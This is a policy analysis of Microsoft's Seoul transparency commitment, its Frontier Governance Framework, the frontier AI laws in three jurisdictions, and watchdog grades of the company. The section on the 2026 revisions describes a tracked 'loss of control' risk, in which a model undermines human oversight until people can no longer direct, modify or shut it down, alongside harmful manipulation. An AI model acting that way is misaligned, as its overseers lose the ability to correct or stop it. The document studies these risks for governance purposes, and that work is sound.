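# Microsoft's Seoul commitment to public transparency and its grade in the Seoul Tracker

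## What did Microsoft promise in Seoul about public transparency?

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Microsoft and fifteen other companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. These are eight voluntary promises about the safety of the most advanced AI models. In Commitment VII, the companies promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the first six. Outside groups have since graded the companies on their promises. One of these groups, the watchdog The Midas Project, launched its Seoul Tracker report card in February 2025.

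Britain and South Korea hosted the summit six months after a first meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. The promises have no legal force. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them on the day, but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

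Only the safety framework had a deadline. A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) classes such documents as risk management policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before Seoul, and according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) these served as models for the commitments. Signatories without a framework had to publish one by the next summit, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates to 10–11 February 2025, in Paris. Microsoft published its framework that month.

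### The promises that Commitment VII covers

Commitment VII is a promise to report on other promises, so its content depends on theirs. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. In paraphrase, the companies said that they will:

- I: assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of a model, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
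- II: set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them;
- III: explain how they will choose and apply measures that keep risks within those thresholds;
- IV: set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or releasing it at all;
- V: keep investing in their ability to do the first four;
- VI: adhere to I–V, with the internal roles and resources that this takes.

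A company can keep Commitment III by writing down how it will choose safeguards, and much of Commitment IV by writing down a procedure. Commitment I requires someone to examine a model. Commitment II requires both writing and testing, because the company has to draft a threshold and then check how close a model has come to it, which produces a result. A company reporting on I–VI could therefore show both documents and results.

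All eight promises apply only to "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. If a model falls short of that standard, a company may release it without meeting any of the promises. The company itself initially decides whether a model meets the standard. OpenAI made a similar decision in 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that episode alongside similar complaints about Google and Meta.

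### The wording of Commitment VII

The companies promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". Because the transparency must be public, a private briefing for officials would not be enough. The meaning of "implementation" is less clear. Implementing a policy ordinarily means carrying it out, and since Commitment VI is a promise to adhere to the rest, transparency on its implementation would seem to mean showing whether the company did adhere. But the commitments don't define the word, and people also use it for turning a general promise into a company rule. In that looser sense, Microsoft implements Commitment II by writing down its thresholds.

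The commitment has two exceptions, both introduced by the phrase "except insofar as". On a natural reading, that phrase lets a company withhold the part of a disclosure that would cause harm, but not the whole disclosure.

A company may hold back information that would increase risk. A full report on whether a model helps with biological weapons might contain dangerous instructions, and a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might help someone steal them. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes dividing such information between the public and the government. The company could tell the public whether it judges its security good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which level it has reached on a five-step security scale from the research organisation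 RAND.

A company may also withhold sensitive commercial information, but only where disclosure would reveal it "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Belfield stresses that the company has to weigh commercial sensitivity against what the public would gain, so sensitivity alone does not justify withholding. The text can also be read as applying this test to the exception for risk, in which case a slight increase in risk would not justify withholding something the public badly needs to know. On either reading, the company does the weighing, and it did not promise to announce that it has withheld something.

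Companies have a separate duty to "trusted actors", which include their home governments (for Microsoft, the United States government). Companies "should still share" with these actors the more detailed information that they cannot publish. "Should" is weaker than the earlier "will", and "as appropriate" weakens the duty further. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has met this duty unless the company or the government talks about it.

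In Commitment VIII, the last on transparency, companies promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society help assess the risks of the companies' models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks.

Belfield's paper is the closest scholarly reading of VII, and a demanding one. It reads VII together with the words "before and during training" in Commitment I, and concludes that VII calls for disclosures about individual training runs, before the model exists. A company could state when it expects training to start and end, how much computing power it will use, how capable it expects the model to be and whether that will bring the model near a risk threshold. It could also name the teams that will test the model and how many weeks they will have. When the model is released, anyone could compare the forecast with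 what happened.

Belfield answers the objection that this is burdensome by arguing that companies already have all of the information, since nobody begins a large training run without a plan. Belfield gives more weight to the commercial objection that dates and computing power may reveal costs and release plans to competitors, and leaves open how to balance that risk against transparency. The names of outside testers are unlikely to be sensitive, by contrast, because companies already publish them after training. However, Belfield writes throughout about what companies "could" share, so the paper is better evidence of how broadly VII might be read than of what Microsoft promised.

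### What the text leaves open

The text sets no format, frequency or required contents for a signatory's reports, and it doesn't specify whether they should come before or after a model's release. The closest thing to a schedule is in the preamble, which provides that a company that changes its approach to the commitments will publish an update explaining why.

Microsoft, Google and five other companies had accepted more specific wording in their July 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, which included a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote the required contents: the safety evaluations conducted, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Commitment VII has no such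 list. The preamble to the Seoul text includes a general pledge to report models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but a company can describe a model's uses without revealing how it performed against a risk threshold.

Even the White House wording proved hard to apply. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke it into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on public evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments. It recommends that future agreements specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and let the public verify it, for instance through a report six months after signing on what each company did for each promise. The Seoul text, which came ten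 months after the first White House pledges, neither specifies such evidence nor provides for public verification.

Nobody has the job of judging whether companies have kept the commitments, either. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published a safety framework. By then, twenty companies had signed the commitments, and the original deadline had passed ten months earlier.

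Google has been accused of breaking its Seoul commitments. It released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short document on how a company built and tested a model, until 16 April. Between those dates, Nolan and Kahn cited Commitment VII among the promises that Google appeared to be breaking. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay a breach of trust, and Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, set out its case clause by clause in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. It based that case on Commitments I and VIII and did not cite VII, perhaps because a breach of such loose wording is difficult to prove.

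In July 2025 the British government, which had co-hosted the summit, was asked in a parliamentary question for its assessment of Google's compliance. The junior technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) gave no assessment in her written answer, *Google*. She replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers. Clark (2025) gave nearly the same reply in *Artificial Intelligence*, when asked how the government was helping to ensure that all the signatories honoured their promises.

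### A weak and a strong reading

Commitment VII has two reasonable readings, because its terms are undefined and no one is appointed to judge compliance. On the weak reading, a company keeps the commitment by publishing a safety framework, which lets the public see its thresholds, tests and procedures. On the strong reading, the company must also publish evidence of what it did under the framework for particular models (implementation reporting).

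Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, publishes a thorough policy in February 2025. The policy says that before any release, Larkfield will test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, rate the danger from low to critical, and send the rating to a committee that can block the release. Over the next year Larkfield releases three models, each with a web page full of speed and coding scores. It publishes no ratings or test results and does not mention the committee again, so a reader of its website cannot tell whether it ran all of the tests or none. Larkfield has kept Commitment VII on the weak reading but not on the strong one. The exceptions would cover the test questions, which might be dangerous to publish, and perhaps some details of method, but probably not a one-word rating such as "low".

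That last difficulty also arises with real companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether developers adhere to their frameworks, and argues that outside reviewers should check.

The text supports the weak reading more than one might expect. Under the preamble, companies will demonstrate how they have met the commitments "by publishing a safety framework", so the framework is the proof. The heading above VII refers to transparency about companies' "approaches" to safety. At the launch, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, spoke of transparency on companies' "plans". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, talked that day about safety frameworks and the need to keep adapting them, and did not mention reporting results.

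The wording of VII suggests that Microsoft promised more than a published framework. If a framework were enough, VII would add almost nothing to the preamble, which already promises one. The exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information would be oddly elaborate, since a policy document seldom reveals much of either kind, while test results can reveal both. The promises under VI and half of II also concern conduct, and a policy written in advance cannot show what a company did. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, seems to have understood VII this way at the launch, when he said companies should be open about how they are "honoring their global commitments".

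The strong reading is better, but a company could rely on the weak one in good faith. California's legislators later avoided this ambiguity in Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI. As METR quotes it, the law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, which makes having a policy and following it separate duties.

Some signatories have also narrowed the gap by promising more in their own frameworks than the weak reading requires. In a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish, for major releases, the scope of testing, the evaluations in each risk category and the reasoning behind the decision to release, with redactions where necessary. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which traces its origin to the Seoul commitments, contains a similar,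 shorter promise to share each model's relevant evaluations and risk classification publicly.

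## What does Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework disclose?

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Both versions disclose a good deal about which dangers Microsoft looks for, how it tests for them and who approves a release, but neither names a Microsoft model or gives a test result. On the strong reading of Commitment VII, the important part is the few sentences where Microsoft promises to publish results later.

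### How the 2025 procedure works

In the first version, Microsoft listed three tracked capabilities, meaning abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The first is giving significant help to someone developing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is giving significant help to someone planning a highly disruptive cyberattack. The third is "advanced autonomy", a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research.

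Microsoft tests only some models directly for these abilities. It first screens a model with a leading indicator assessment, which uses benchmarks for six general skills: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. This assumes that dangerous abilities grow out of general ones, so a model that is unremarkable at all six is unlikely to be dangerous. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, presumably because an easier test would leave too little room to measure a large improvement.

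Under the 2025 rules, a model needed screening if a Microsoft team was optimising it for "frontier capabilities", if Microsoft otherwise expected it to have them, or if its pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) used more than 10^26 computing operations. Microsoft promised to screen such a model during pre-training, after pre-training, before release, and then at least every six months.

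Only a model that demonstrated frontier capabilities went on to closer testing. According to a footnote, the model had to make a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six skills, or beat the best in most of them. If a Microsoft model only matched its strongest rivals, the Seoul commitments would apply to it, but Microsoft's own procedure would not require the closer testing.

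Microsoft calls that closer testing a deeper capability assessment. Testers try to bring out the most that the model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further) or connecting it to tools, with resources comparable to those of a realistic attacker. They then weigh the results against circumstances outside the model, such as how much help people could already get from existing tools. The outcome is a rating for each tracked capability. For advanced autonomy, the four levels are:

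- **Low:** the model can complete a small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour.
- **Medium:** it can complete software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs a person to step in when complex errors arise.
- **High:** it can complete a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and recover from complex errors, or it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert.
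- **Critical:** it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly speeding it up.

Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules for responsible AI. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft describes the levels in words rather than test scores to stay flexible while the science of testing is young, but the levels could be criticized as vague.

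For a model rated high, the security measures include encrypting the weights and limiting access to them, with the aim of keeping out most cybercrime groups and malicious insiders. A model rated critical requires the highest level of security, though Microsoft concedes that the practices for it need further work. Other safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for abuse and releasing the model in stages. Microsoft then rates the model again, and the rating must fall to low or medium. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

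The executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the ratings from before and after mitigation, along with a recommendation, which must include arguments that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. Microsoft did not promise to publish the recommendation or the officers' reasons, or to announce a pause.

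### What Microsoft promises to publish

The framework's central disclosure promise is that information about a model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and the model's risk classification "will be shared publicly". Microsoft kept the sentence in 2026. Publishing a model's risk classification would show outsiders that Microsoft had applied the framework to that model and what it had concluded, so keeping this promise would count as implementation reporting.

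Microsoft qualifies the promise by saying it will take care to minimise information that could create safety or security risks, and to protect commercially sensitive information. These exceptions resemble those in Commitment VII, but in this sentence Microsoft does not commit to weighing commercial sensitivity against the benefit to society.

The framework sets no deadline for publishing a model's risk rating and leaves open which rating Microsoft will publish. If a model rates high on cyberattacks before mitigation and medium afterwards, publishing only "medium" would arguably satisfy the wording, but readers would not learn that the model's safety depends on its safeguards working.

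Microsoft also promises documentation for people who build on a model, summarising the evaluation results, the deeper capability assessment and the safeguards. Microsoft suggests, for example, listing tasks that the model reliably fails but would have to perform to be rated high or critical. That would be a sensible way to support a low rating without publishing dangerous detail. But the promise appears in a list of example safety measures, and Microsoft does not specify that the documentation will be public.

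Neither promise clearly covers a model that Microsoft screened and found unremarkable. Such a model never gets a deeper capability assessment, so it has no risk classification to publish. Microsoft could count the screening scores among the "relevant evaluations", but it does not commit to doing so. When a model's documentation contains no rating, readers therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft screened the model out, never screened it, or withheld the rating. Microsoft could make this clear by adding one sentence that states the screening result.

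The 2025 text was weak on changes to the framework itself. Its section on updates ends with a promise to publish them when Microsoft adopts them, but only "where appropriate". This wording leaves unclear whether Microsoft could delay publication or skip it altogether, despite the pledge in the Seoul preamble to explain changes publicly.

### What changed in February 2026

| Provision | February 2025 | February 2026 |
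|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | Four levels for each capability | Same levels for the original three; none for the two additions |
| Models that need screening | Models with actual or expected optimisation for frontier capabilities, or more than 10^26 operations in pre-training | Models within the scope of frontier AI laws, plus substantially fine-tuned models |
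| Definition of "frontier capabilities" | In a footnote | None |
| Repeat screening | At least every six months | At least every six months, with an extra check after post-training |
| Repeat deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a released model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for all material revisions |
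| Role of outside evaluators | No promise to disclose it | Disclosure "where applicable" |

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human oversight until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down, and harmful manipulation as the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs strategically and on a large scale. For both, Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test models and how much risk to accept. This leaves a gap in the disclosure promise, because Microsoft bases its ratings on thresholds and has no basis for publishing a rating on either capability until it sets them.

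In a passage quoted by METR, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Microsoft cites the Code as one reason for the revision. It may have drafted such tiers privately, but its public framework has none for the two additions.

Microsoft deleted the footnote defining frontier capabilities but kept the rule that a model demonstrating them must undergo a deeper capability assessment. The old definition was demanding, but outsiders could compare it with published benchmark scores. Microsoft now decides which models receive a risk classification without a public definition of those capabilities. Its change log does not specifically mention the deletion, though it may fall under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

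Microsoft's framework no longer requires it to repeat deeper assessments every six months, but the screening still recurs on that schedule and should catch a model that has improved through fine-tuning or better tools. The new rule could, however, miss improvements in testing, because Microsoft's examples of a material change all concern the model. A fixed schedule would require Microsoft to assess older models again after researchers found a better way to bring out dangerous abilities.

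The new version is plainly better on publication. Microsoft now has to publish every material revision within 30 days, and it briefly explains most of the changes in the change log. There it attributes the longer gap between framework reviews to regulatory obligations, and the new timing of deeper assessments to "emerging industry standards", which it does not name.

### Which models the three laws cover

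Since February 2026, the framework's scope has depended mainly on how laws define a frontier model. Microsoft names three laws as examples: the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

The EU law sets the lowest threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above a cumulative 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing "systemic risk". A company can contest that classification, and the Commission can also apply it to a model below 10^25. The systemic-risk class is the natural counterpart to Microsoft's "frontier" models, though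 the law doesn't use that word for it.

The EU law requires companies to make little information public. A company must publish a summary of the content it used to train its model. It must also give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and information about the model's capabilities and limitations to businesses that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also test for and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

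Companies can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. At least every twelve months, the company must also assess whether it has followed the framework and note any lapses and the reasons for them. In its own framework, Microsoft promises only "an explicit discussion" of possible improvements at that interval.

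California's law has a higher threshold but requires developers to publish much more. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 operations. Its fullest duties apply when the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Microsoft easily passes the revenue test, so it has these duties if it has trained, or begun to train, a model that large.

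If such a developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which probably explains the same deadline in Microsoft's revision. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
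- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model.

This is, in effect, implementation reporting. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details but, unlike Commitment VII, requires the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

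New York's law uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and requires nearly the same reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", and the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, so Microsoft's voluntary promise to publish risk classifications could become enforceable for the models the law covers.

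The new scope is wider than the old one in some respects and narrower in others. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations fell below Microsoft's old computing threshold but exceeds the EU's. California also counts operations from both pre-training and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards, whereas Microsoft's old threshold counted only pre-training. If Microsoft used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model would cross California's threshold of 10^26.

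However, Microsoft no longer has to screen a smaller model just because it is optimising the model for frontier capabilities. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations is out of scope unless the Commission designates it or another frontier law applies, so one that performed unusually well for its size could go unscreened. The advantage of the legal test is that it doesn't depend on Microsoft's own expectations, and anyone who knows how much computing power was used to train a model can check most cases.

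Microsoft will screen a fine-tuned model, whether its own or another company's, if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission uses the same fraction to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on the legal duties of its provider, and expects most modifications to stay below it. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure for another company's model, it uses a third of 10^25 operations. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines use the same fallback for systemic-risk models, which supports reading Microsoft's scope as starting at that tier.

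Under these thresholds, EU law requires Microsoft to assess the risks of a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and to deal with the AI Office, but California's and New York's reporting duties do not apply. The public's best basis for expecting to see such a model's risk classification is still Microsoft's own promise.

### Did Microsoft change its operational policy?

Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, reported on 2 September that Microsoft had published its third annual report on its AI governance. In that report, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Microsoft says it revised its Frontier Governance Framework to align with emerging regulation and reflect internal and external feedback. It says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" but give the public a clearer view of how it evaluates models,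 engages outside evaluators and supports internal reporting.

That is fair for much of the framework. Microsoft left the original thresholds, the executive sign-off and the promise to pause essentially unchanged. The 2026 version also has new passages on risk modelling, in which Microsoft works out the most important scenarios, the likely attackers and the technical obstacles they would face. These passages may only describe what Microsoft's staff already did.

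The statement is hard to reconcile with the new scope and schedule. Rules about which models to test, and how often, are operational policy in the ordinary sense. The change log lists "adjusting the cadence" of deeper assessments and aligning the framework's scope with regulation. Elsewhere in the transparency report, Microsoft writes that it updated the framework to address loss-of-control risk, which sounds like more than a clarification.

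Microsoft's conduct may nonetheless have stayed the same. It may still repeat deeper assessments every six months, although the framework no longer requires it. It may have stopped before February 2026, contrary to the first version of the framework. Or perhaps no model had yet needed a deeper assessment, so there was nothing to repeat. Only reporting on particular models could show which is true.

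## How did the Seoul Tracker and other assessors grade Microsoft?

The Midas Project is a small watchdog non-profit, founded in early 2024, that monitors the leading AI companies and presses them to keep their safety promises, so its grades are a critic's judgement rather than an audit. Most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. In an early funding application, its founder, Tyler Johnston, reported being the only full-time employee. By then the group had co-led a petition against OpenAI and campaigned to get an AI coding start-up to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

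The Seoul Tracker gave each original signatory a verdict on whether it had fulfilled its promise, judged on five components, and a letter grade for the quality of its policy.

The Midas Project (2025) announced the first results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to fulfil at least one component. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

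When the tracker came out, Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. Still, both compliance and quality were much worse than Johnston had hoped, and the policies seemed to differ mostly in how vague they were.

Microsoft's framework was less than three weeks old when the results came out. That was too soon for much evidence of how Microsoft was applying it, so there was little to judge except the text.

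### What is known about Microsoft's result

A secondary listing of the tracker's results marks Microsoft as "Fulfilled", one of six companies with that verdict. This is consistent with the press release's figure of ten failures among sixteen companies.

Microsoft's letter grade is not known. The press release names only Anthropic's grade, which shows only that Microsoft scored no higher than B-. An F seems unlikely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks that December. Six of the sixteen signatories in AGORA's copy of the commitments, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral AI, were not among the twelve, and they probably received the six Fs because they had published nothing.

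The Midas Project graded Microsoft "Fulfilled" on what it describes as a promise to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies, meaning policies with limits that a company will not cross. That promise falls mostly under Commitments I to IV, so "Fulfilled" is not a grade on Commitment VII. The Seoul text contains eight promises and the tracker has five components. Neither the press release nor the group's home page lists the components, so public transparency may or may not be one of them. If it is, Microsoft presumably passed because of its new framework, which would satisfy only the weak reading of VII.

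Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies. The February 2025 results predate Microsoft's revised framework by a year, and it is unknown whether Microsoft's grade has changed since then.

A company could fulfil every component and get no better than a B-, because the verdict on fulfilment is separate from the grade. Commitment II requires a company to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and a framework that contains such thresholds meets that requirement. The grade depends on how good the thresholds are, such as whether they cover the main dangers and whether two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

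The quality of a company's thresholds is not fully separate from whether it kept its promise, because Commitment II also requires companies to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company whose thresholds are too vague to check has not fulfilled the commitment. If the secondary listing is right, The Midas Project thought Microsoft's thresholds were not that vague.

### Were Microsoft's thresholds vague?

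The Midas Project found that risk thresholds were vague and "non-comprehensive" at all the companies, and named OpenAI and Microsoft as examples.

Microsoft's 2025 framework, which tracked three capabilities, was fairly criticised as incomplete. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI gave Microsoft 25% for its coverage of well-known risks and 0% for explaining why it had left others out. The two capabilities Microsoft added in 2026 have no thresholds yet.

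Some parts of the framework are vaguer than others. The levels for advanced autonomy depend largely on how long a task would take a person, so a tester could assemble tasks of each length and see which ones the model completes. People would still disagree over which tasks to choose, but they could start from the lengths in the framework.

The weapons capability is harder to define precisely because it depends on whether a model's help is "significant". Researchers usually call such help "uplift", meaning the difference between what a person can do with the model and without it. Suppose ten biology graduates use a model to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, while ten others use only a search engine. The first group gets six of the twelve steps right on average, and the second gets four. One assessor could call the help significant because it raised performance by half, while another could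 disagree because neither group came close to finishing. The framework gives no figure for what counts as significant, even though that judgment may decide whether a model is rated high, which triggers extra safeguards, or medium, which does not.

Stelling and colleagues make the same complaint about most of the industry, citing thresholds that depend on "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. They gave Microsoft 10% for numerical thresholds. Seven other companies also scored 10% or below, and no company scored above 25%.

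Microsoft uses words instead of scores to stay flexible, and this approach has some merit. A benchmark that seems demanding one year may be easy the next, and a number chosen before anyone understands the danger can be precise but wrong. Other companies have also moved away from numbers. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI research moving at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace, then replaced this with substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may make such changes because they discovered that the original commitment was badly calibrated.

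But the need for flexibility explains only the missing numbers. SaferAI's researchers also scored how well each company defined its thresholds in words, giving Microsoft 25% and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 50% each. Meta describes a model that could break into a fully patched company network protected by multi-factor authentication, from start to finish, without human help. That description doesn't rely on a test score, so it would not become obsolete when a benchmark does. Microsoft could write something similar for weapons, at least for the less sensitive parts of the process, without giving up flexibility over testing.

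A case involving xAI shows why outsiders care about specific thresholds. The company's draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, according to an analysis cited by Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, released in August, no longer had those thresholds. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft had been specific. If a threshold is as vague as "significant" help, a company can interpret it differently without changing the text, and may not even realise it has done so.

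### Microsoft's scores in the SaferAI study

The SaferAI study is the most detailed assessment of Microsoft's framework. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) and marked down phrases like "may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team then combined the scores into four equally weighted areas.

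| Area | Microsoft | Median of twelve companies | Highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 24% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

An appendix to the study puts Microsoft at 27% on governance and 19% overall, a difference too small to matter.

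These low percentages are measured against an "aspirational benchmark", which the researchers deliberately took from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would still score only 51%. It is therefore more useful to compare Microsoft with the other companies. Its overall score is average, but its results are uneven across the criteria.

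Microsoft tied for last place on identifying risks, mainly because it described no method for working out how a dangerous ability could lead to harm. It ranked second on securing its models, with 49% to Amazon's 74%. It also scored 75% for matching its tests to the resources of a realistic attacker, and had the highest score of all, 90%, for describing its governance structure.

The study discloses that SaferAI has a conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. This has little bearing on Microsoft's percentages, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on Microsoft's rank.

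The scores also apply to the 2025 framework, and the revision would probably raise some and lower others. Microsoft's 75% for how often it evaluates models and its high mark for describing its governance rested partly on six-monthly schedules that it has since loosened. The revision's longer list of risks and new passages on risk modelling should raise Microsoft's score for identifying risks.

### What the transparency score measures

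Two parts of the study are directly relevant to Commitment VII. Microsoft scored 64% on "transparency of evaluation results", the same as OpenAI and below only Anthropic, which scored 77%. The median company scored far lower, and two scored zero. Microsoft's 64% combines 75% for sharing results with the people who need them and 0% for letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, which none of the twelve companies promised to do. Microsoft also scored 75% for reporting externally on its risks, and no company scored higher.

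Microsoft therefore did far better on transparency than its overall score of 18% implies. The overall score hardly reflects transparency because transparency has so little weight in it. Transparency of evaluation results counts for a tenth of one half of one of the four areas, or 1.25% of the total, and the transparency section under governance counts for another 1.25%. If Microsoft had scored 100% on both, its overall score would have risen by about one percentage point. About 97% of the weight goes to other criteria, so the 18% is poor evidence about Microsoft's transparency.

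A more serious limitation of the 64% is that Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, not model cards or anything else that companies publish about particular models. They gave Microsoft credit because its framework promises to share evaluations and risk classifications publicly, so Microsoft could have earned the same 64% without ever publishing a classification.

The researchers assessed only frameworks because a framework is a standing commitment, while a model card may record something a company did once. Companies also publish such different amounts that a wider comparison might favour the largest. The researchers warn that their method may overrate a company that promises a lot and does little, and underrate one that does more than it writes down. As an example of overrating, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing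 evaluation results.

The scores also involve some judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. In scoring the transparency of Microsoft's results, they credit the company with apparently sharing substantial detail about its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Yet they give it 10% for sharing information with industry peers and governments. The two criteria differ, but another assessor could easily have scored them closer together.

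How much a low score matters depends partly on what frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between using a framework to develop a company's own practices, where loose wording is useful, and using it to let outsiders hold the company to account, where loose wording defeats the purpose. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to developing internal practices. Commitment VII is about accountability to outsiders, and for that purpose the vagueness of Microsoft's thresholds is a defect. The public learns little from a published "medium" rating if nobody outside Microsoft can work out what would have made it "high".

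### Assessments of what companies did

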